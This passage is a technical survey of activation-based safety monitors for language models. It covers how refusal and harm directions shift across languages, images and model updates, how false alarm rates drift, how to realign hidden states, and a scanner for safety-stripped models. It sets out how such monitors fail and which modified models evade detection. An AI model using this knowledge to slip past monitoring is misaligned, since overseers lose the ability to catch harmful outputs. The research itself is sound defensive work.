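Such an overlap can cause false alarms, as in this invented example. Suppose a harm direction has a cosine of 0.3 with the direction that distinguishes Hindi from English, and translating an English prompt into Hindi moves its hidden state by 10 along the language direction. The harm score then rises by 3, although the request is the same. If the scores of harmless English prompts have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5, a threshold two standard deviations above the mean is also 3. About 2.5% of harmless English prompts would trigger an alarm, compared with half of harmless Hindi prompts. The developer can correct this by subtracting each language's own mean.

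The best layer to monitor can also differ between languages. In the Llama model, the features that predict harmful answers were most informative at layer 19 for English, but between layers 26 and 28 for Arabic, German, Hindi and Vietnamese. Subtracting a mean doesn't help if the signal has barely formed at the layer the monitor reads.

Still, the multilingual results don't rule out a direction that works in many languages. Ermellino and colleagues' linear classifier worked in 17 languages. It classified the text itself, whereas Upadhyaya and Sikdar looked for signs that the model was about to give a harmful answer, and those signs may depend more on the language. Upadhyaya and Sikdar also compared only the top five features of each kind, and a model could have many similar features that rank just below the top five.

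Images and audio cause a problem that a new threshold can't fix. In *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) computed a refusal direction r from harmful text requests by subtracting the average hidden state of the requests the model answered from the average of those it refused. They also measured a drift direction g, the average change in hidden state when the same request includes images or sound, and removed its component along r.

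The text-based refusal direction still worked to some extent for images and audio. But the further inputs drifted along g, the more the refused and answered harmful requests overlapped on r, and the more often attacks succeeded. Images alone caused the largest drift. When the two groups overlap, any threshold on r misclassifies many requests. Because both groups were harmful requests, the experiment shows only indirectly how well a monitor would separate harmful inputs from harmless ones.

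Subtracting the drift at the layer the monitor reads would do nothing, because g is perpendicular to r and therefore

r · (h − λg) = r · h.

Guo and colleagues instead subtracted it at earlier layers and let the model continue. Harmful inputs then moved much further along the refusal direction in later layers than harmless ones did. A version that adjusts the strength of the correction to each input lowered the average attack success rate on Qwen2.5-Omni-3B from 66% to 21%. A monitor that only reads hidden states can't get this benefit, because the correction has to change the model's computation.

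### A narrow contrast can be stable

A monitor that uses only one singular direction needs only that direction to be stable. The Davis–Kahan bound on how far a direction can rotate is tightest when that direction has much more variance than the rest, and developers can arrange this by decomposing the differences between activations on carefully matched pairs of inputs.

In the earlier example with two axes, the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts had a length of 4. The totals along the axes were 17 and 9, a gap of 8. If the length were 8, the totals would be 65 and 9, a gap of 56. The gap grows with the square of the length, while the sampling error grows roughly in proportion to the length, so the top direction becomes more stable as the classes move apart. The weaker directions don't become more stable this way and may still rotate freely. A difference of means avoids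 the problem of nearly equal eigenvalues because it involves no ranking.

The results of Sharma and colleagues suggest that very different requests share the same contrast between refusing and complying. Before they removed the decision directions, the planes for different categories in Llama-3-8B had an average overlap of 0.83. Removing one category's plane from the hidden states changed the model's preference for refusing by 4.1 units on a log-probability scale for that category, and by 3.7 on average for the others. Removing random planes had hardly any effect.

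A monitor could use such a shared direction for many kinds of harmful request, but an operator couldn't tell from it which kind had triggered the alarm. Its stability would also apply only to inputs like those tested. Before relying on it for a new language or type of input, the developer should score labelled examples of that type with the direction and threshold unchanged. If the AUROC is still high but the false positive rate has risen, a new mean or threshold may be enough. If the AUROC has fallen, the monitor needs a different direction, layer or token.

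## Do the directions survive a change of model version?

Developers often change a model after deploying it. They may fine-tune it on new data, or quantize it (store its weights with fewer bits) to make it cheaper to run. A frozen monitor keeps its directions and threshold through these changes, so it then reads hidden states from a model it wasn't calibrated on.

Almost all direct tests of frozen monitors use trained probes. Their results are relevant to singular directions because both kinds of monitor take a dot product with a fixed vector. But the results don't show whether an SVD of the new model's hidden states would recover the old directions.

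### One test with singular directions

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ZO-Act*, tracked singular directions through fine-tuning, though not for safety. Their method changes a layer's weights only along the top singular directions of the layer's input activations. It computes these directions only once, so the researchers checked whether they go out of date. They fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3-8B on judging whether one sentence implies another, then recomputed the directions at three depths. The squared cosine between the old and new top directions was close to 1 at every depth. For the top 32 directions together, the average overlap was slightly lower but still high.

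This result is encouraging, but it covers only one model and one narrow task. The decomposition doesn't subtract the average activation, so the top direction probably points towards that average. It could stay the same between versions even if a weaker direction for harm changed a lot. Averaging over 32 directions could also hide a large change in one of them.

Comparing whole hidden states can also miss changes in a harm signal. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) reports that hidden states kept a cosine above 0.96 with their old values on four fine-tuning tasks, while the cosine between sparse autoencoder features fell as low as 0.557. If two vectors have equal lengths and a cosine of 0.96, the squared length of their difference is 8% of either vector's squared length, and a harm signal can easily be smaller than that.

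### Keep the old directions or compute new ones?

Keeping the old directions only makes sense if the new model's coordinates have the same roles as the old model's. Fine-tuning and quantization start from the existing weights, so the roles mostly carry over. They don't carry over between separately trained models. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, moved ordinary probes between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and the probes did no better than chance even though the two models have the same hidden state size and number of layers.

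Alternatively, the developer can run the calibration set through the new model and decompose the resulting activations. The new directions will fit the new model, but their ranks and signs may change, as they can with a new calibration sample. The ranks can change even if no direction moves, because fine-tuning may give a lower-ranked direction more variance than the one above it.

The developer can fix both problems by matching each new direction to the old one with the largest absolute cosine and flipping it if the cosine is negative. If directions with nearly equal variances have mixed, there may be no clear match, and the developer has to compare whole subspaces using principal angles.

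Directions that come from a change in the weights are less likely to carry over. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) compares the top 16 singular directions of the weight changes from two training runs on the same data. The overlap was 0.26 to 0.54 in two small models. When the runs used different data, the overlap in one of those models was 0.12 to 0.13, and random directions would give 0.02 to 0.04. *CERSA* (2026) found that the singular subspaces of the attention weights themselves stayed more than 99.5% similar after fine-tuning. Both results can be true because the change is small compared with the weights. A developer who monitors directions from a fine-tuning shift should therefore recompute them after every training run and check that their names still fit.

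### How much does AUROC fall?

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) trained linear probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests that a model should refuse. It then froze the probes, applied up to 12 updates to each model, and tested the probes again at six layers. Each probe had five versions trained on different samples, which gave 2,520 combinations in total.

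| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization to 8 or 4 bits with a standard library | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Other weight-only quantization | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43% | 14% |
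| QLoRA (LoRA on a quantized model) | 240 | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

It is not surprising that the probes survived quantization, which, unlike fine-tuning, is meant to preserve what the model computes. The exact percentages for fine-tuning are less certain than the 1,680 cells suggest, because those cells come from only four LoRA or QLoRA adapters per model, and the merged versions reuse the same adapters. However, Duan trained one adapter from three random starts and got similar results each time.

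The loss of accuracy also depended heavily on what the monitor was meant to detect. Over all the updates, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cells for personal information, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for requests to refuse. One of the adapters taught the models to remove personal information from text, which may have moved the features that the privacy probes use. Duan also suggests that such narrow features lie along directions with little variance, which fine-tuning displaces more easily. If so, a monitor that keeps only the strongest singular directions would avoid the unstable ones, but it would have little information about personal data even before an update.

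Fine-tuning usually moved the signal away from the old direction without erasing it. When Duan retrained probes on the updated models, the new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC.

Duan also tried to predict which monitors would fail, using only information available before testing the updated model. The predictions ranked the cells better than simple averages of past results in three of four tests, but the improvement was unclear when the model itself was new. Developers could use such a ranking to decide which monitors to recheck first.

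### Directions can rotate without much loss

Probes can withstand larger changes to a model better than Duan's results might suggest. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models, which have had no instruction training. Tsatsos then ran each probe unchanged on two successors of its base model: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by distillation (fine-tuning the base model on another model's answers).

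The difference-of-means direction between unsafe and safe prompts rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words. On a separate test set, the changes were −0.015 to +0.053.

If the two classes form equal round clouds and the direction separating them rotates by θ, a fixed probe keeps cos θ of the original separation. AUROC is Φ(s/√2), where s is the distance between the class averages in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the distilled Llama model, a newly trained probe had an AUROC of 0.930. The measured rotation of 35° should reduce the separation to 82% and the AUROC to 0.886, but the old probe reached 0.897. In all four distilled models, the old probes kept between 88% and 98% of the separation, more than the angle predicted.

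One explanation is that part of the rotation was perpendicular to the probe's weight vector, so it didn't affect the scores. The rotation also wasn't specific to safety. Tsatsos built 38 other directions from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", and distillation rotated them by similar amounts. The angle between the old and new directions is therefore a poor way to tell whether a monitor still works.

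The choice of layers may explain part of the disagreement with Duan. Tsatsos used layers where the classes separated well, while Duan's figures combine six fixed layers, including some that a developer probably wouldn't monitor.

The false alarm rate in Tsatsos's experiments was less stable than the AUROC. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming prompts in the base models and 38% to 68% in the distilled ones.

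### A stable AUROC can come with many more false alarms

Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve with a mean of 0, and those of harmful prompts follow one with a mean of 2. Both have a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of harmless prompts. Then an update changes every score by the same amount:

| Change in every score | AUROC | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts flagged |
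|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 1% | 37% |
| +1.3 | 0.92 | 15% | 83% |
| −1.3 | 0.92 | 0.01% | 5% |

Adding the same number to every score doesn't change AUROC, which depends only on which of two prompts scores higher. But if the threshold stays at 2.33 after scores rise by 1.3, a harmless prompt needs to be only 1.03 standard deviations above the new average to trigger an alarm. About 15% of harmless prompts score that high, so false alarms in a million harmless exchanges would rise from 10,000 to about 150,000.

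Singular directions have the same problem. If an update moves the average hidden state from m to m′, the average score on vₖ shifts by vₖ · (m′ − m), even if vₖ is still a good direction.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured almost exactly this. They set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with a public successor. They tested 16 updates, two of them on two datasets, which gave 18 cells. These are some of the results:

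| Update | Change in false positive rate | Harmful prompts flagged before | After | AUROC before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to chat | × 17.4 | 40% | 79% | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to chat | × 6.8 | 41% | 68% | 0.920 | 0.921 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base to chat | × 1.6 | 37% | 43% | 0.909 | 0.913 |
| Llama 3 8B chat to Llama 3.1 8B chat | × 2.3 | 77% | 84% | 0.981 | 0.981 |
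| Mistral 7B chat, version 0.1 to 0.2 | × 0.055 | 74% | 37% | 0.978 | 0.973 |

In the first row, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The factor of 17.4 is an average of the ratios from 1,000 random splits of the prompts, so it differs from the ratio of these two averages.) AUROC fell by 0.0058, the largest change in any of the 18 cells. None of the cells met Duan's criteria for a failing monitor. The change in the last row is more dangerous because the monitor flagged fewer prompts and missed far more harmful ones.

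The false positive rate at least doubled in ten cells and fell by more than half in one. In four of the ten, the uncertainty range extended below a twofold increase. Eight of the ten were among the nine cells in the first group of tests, where almost all the updates turned a base model into a chat model. The second group mostly covered updates between chat models. The two groups also used different input formats, so the kind of update may not explain the difference.

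Real updates can spread the scores out as well as shift them. If the mean stays at 0 but the standard deviation rises to 1.5, the threshold of 2.33 flags about 6% of harmless prompts. In the second group, the change in the mean alone accounted for the new false positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 73% of 63 cells. Adding the change in spread raised this to 90%.

The effect of fine-tuning on a probe can also depend on the training data. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral 7B for 25 steps on either general instructions or a safety dataset. With the general data, the false positive rate was at most 1.6 times its target at any layer. With the safety data, it reached 21 times the target at the worst layer. At the layer they had chosen for the probe, fine-tuning on the safety data shifted the average hidden state of harmless prompts almost perpendicular to the probe's direction, with a cosine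 of 0.04. But the shift was so large that even its small component along the probe's direction raised the scores substantially.

### Resetting the threshold

A developer can detect most of these failures by running stored harmless prompts through the new model and counting how many exceed the threshold. In the first group, across all the layers tested, this check detected 94% of the cases where the false positive rate had at least doubled or halved, and correctly raised no alarm in 89% of the others. A rule based on Duan's AUROC criteria detected 2% of the cases where the rate had changed that much.

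The developer can correct the threshold without new labels by scoring the same prompts with the new model and picking the threshold that flags 1% of them. In the first group of tests, this returned the average false positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. For the Mistral chat model in the table's first row, it also lowered the share of harmful prompts flagged from 79% to 35%, slightly below the original 40%. The share had risen to 79% because the old threshold was too low for the new model's scores.

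The harmless prompts should resemble the ones the monitor will process. Shire and Kim cite a concurrent study in which resetting the threshold worked only if the prompts came from the same population as those used to validate the original threshold.

If a monitor uses standardised scores, the developer could recompute the mean and standard deviation along each old direction. The new statistics must come from the same mix of inputs as before. Shire and Kim trained a probe on prompts of which half were harmful, then re-estimated its input statistics from traffic with only 1% harmful prompts. The false positive rate rose to about 5 to 24 times its target.

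### Realigning the hidden states

If the update has made the scores worse at ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones, a new threshold can't help. The developer can instead try to map the new hidden states back to the old ones. This requires running the same set of prompts through both models, but the prompts don't need labels.

Let X hold the old hidden states and Y the new ones, with one row per prompt and the average row subtracted from each matrix. Orthogonal Procrustes finds the rotation or reflection Q that makes YQ as close as possible to X in total squared error. Since Q doesn't change lengths, minimising the error is the same as maximising the trace of QᵀYᵀX. The solution comes from an SVD:

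YᵀX = U S Vᵀ, and Q = UVᵀ.

This holds because the trace equals Σ σᵢzᵢᵢ, where Z = VᵀQᵀU. Z is orthogonal, so none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum is largest when every zᵢᵢ equals 1, which makes Z the identity matrix and gives Q = UVᵀ.

Suppose four prompts have these hidden states before and after an update that turns the whole space by 90°:

| Prompt | Old state | New state | Old score on (1, 0) | New score on (1, 0) |
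|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | (−3, 0) | (0, −3) | −3 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |

Here YᵀX has rows (0, −2) and (18, 0), with singular values 18 and 2. The solution Q has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). Multiplying the first new state by Q gives the old state, (3, 0), and the other three also return to their old positions. The developer can get the same scores without changing the hidden states by replacing the direction v with Qv, which is (0, 1).

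Decomposing the new states directly would give the same axis, but possibly as (0, −1). Procrustes gets the sign right because it uses the pairing between old and new states, but it needs many prompts. With 200 prompts and 4,096 coordinates, the data determine Q on fewer than 200 dimensions, and Q's effect on the rest is arbitrary.

In a separate test of 216 cells, Duan found 111 that needed repair, and realignment without labels repaired all of them. The standard for success was lenient, since a repair only had to recover half of the lost AUROC or bring it above 0.70, but typical results were much better. Privacy probes returned to an AUROC of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates.

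Duan doesn't specify how to fit the map, so Shire and Kim tried both Procrustes and ridge regression, which can also stretch and shrink the hidden states. AUROC stayed high with either map, as it had without one, but the false positive rate often remained wrong. Across 27 cases, nine from each of three groups of updates, it was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in 13 cases with Procrustes and in all 27 with ridge regression.

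One likely reason is that both methods minimise the error over all coordinates, whereas the false positive rate depends on the few harmless prompts with the highest scores on one direction. Procrustes also can't undo a change in overall scale. After realigning a monitor, a developer should therefore reset its threshold using the mapped hidden states.

### Monitors that move between different models

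Realignment requires a new map for every update. Bakker and Louizos avoid this by describing each input by its angles to a shared set of reference inputs. For a hidden state h and a reference state a, the angle is

arccos(h · a / (‖h‖‖a‖)).

In the safety tests, the probe's input was 600 angles, one for each reference prompt, instead of the model's own coordinates. Rotating the whole activation space leaves the angles unchanged. The method also works between models with different numbers of layers and coordinates, because it joins the hidden states from all the layers into one vector before calculating the angles.

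The researchers trained probes to predict whether a model's answer was unsafe and applied them to other models without retraining. On one dataset, AUROC was 0.864 after the transfer, compared with 0.949 for a probe trained on the target model. On another, it was 0.836, compared with 0.875. The losses were larger for detection at a 10% false positive rate, which is closer to how a monitor would operate. These probes also survived quantization and fine-tuning of two Qwen models better than ordinary probes.

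Transfer to other model families was less reliable. On the first dataset, AUROC fell to 0.63 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.575 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, though these estimates are noisy because the newer models gave few unsafe answers. Transfer failed more clearly when probes had to predict whether a model would solve a maths problem correctly. Transferred probes reached only 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B. A probe trained on that model reached about 0.785, so the information was present, but the rule learned from other models didn't fit it.

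### Using the changes to detect altered safety training

A change in the geometry can also be useful evidence that a model's safety training has been modified. People often share modified versions of open models that no longer refuse harmful requests, and a company could deploy one by mistake. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) describes a scanner, AMS, that looks for these changes in geometry. For each of three safety concepts, it runs 16 pairs of contrasting prompts through a model and computes the difference-of-means direction.

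AMS has two tests. The first measures how many standard deviations separate the two classes along the direction, and passes a model if the result is above 3.5. The second compares the model with a trusted original, and passes it if the cosine between their directions is above 0.8 and the separation changes by less than 20%.

Messenger tested 14 models and found four kinds of alteration:

| Alteration | Example | Separation | Harmful requests answered | Detected by |
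|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training absent or removed | Dolphin 2.9 | 1.3 | 95% | Both tests |
| Refusal direction removed from the weights | A modified Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3 | 93% | Both tests |
| Refusal direction rotated | A modified Gemma 2 9B | 4.5 | 100% | Second test only |
| Fine-tuning that leaves the geometry intact | DarkIdol, based on Llama 3.1 8B | 5.5 | 97% | Neither test |

The first test classified 10 of the 14 models correctly when Messenger set the limits for each model using the other 13. Two of the four errors were arguably mistakes in the labels. In one of them, AMS flagged an official Mistral chat model that answered 95% of harmful requests. But 16 pairs are very few, and in 26 of 42 measurements the 95% confidence interval for the separation included the pass mark.

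The second test has a more basic problem, which is that a cosine limit near 0.8 may not distinguish tampering from a routine update. The modified Gemma model had an average cosine of about 0.84 with the original, and its separation changed by about 15%, so it would pass both limits on those figures. Messenger counts it as detected because the cosine was lower at some layers, down to 0.70. Tsatsos measured rotations of up to 35° after ordinary distillation, which correspond to cosines as low as 0.82. The two studies calculate their directions differently, so their numbers aren't strictly comparable.

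DarkIdol shows that a model can keep its internal distinction between harmful and harmless requests and still answer the harmful ones. AMS can't detect that kind of change. But a frozen monitor for harmful requests might still work on such a model, because the separation it relies on is almost as large as in the original.
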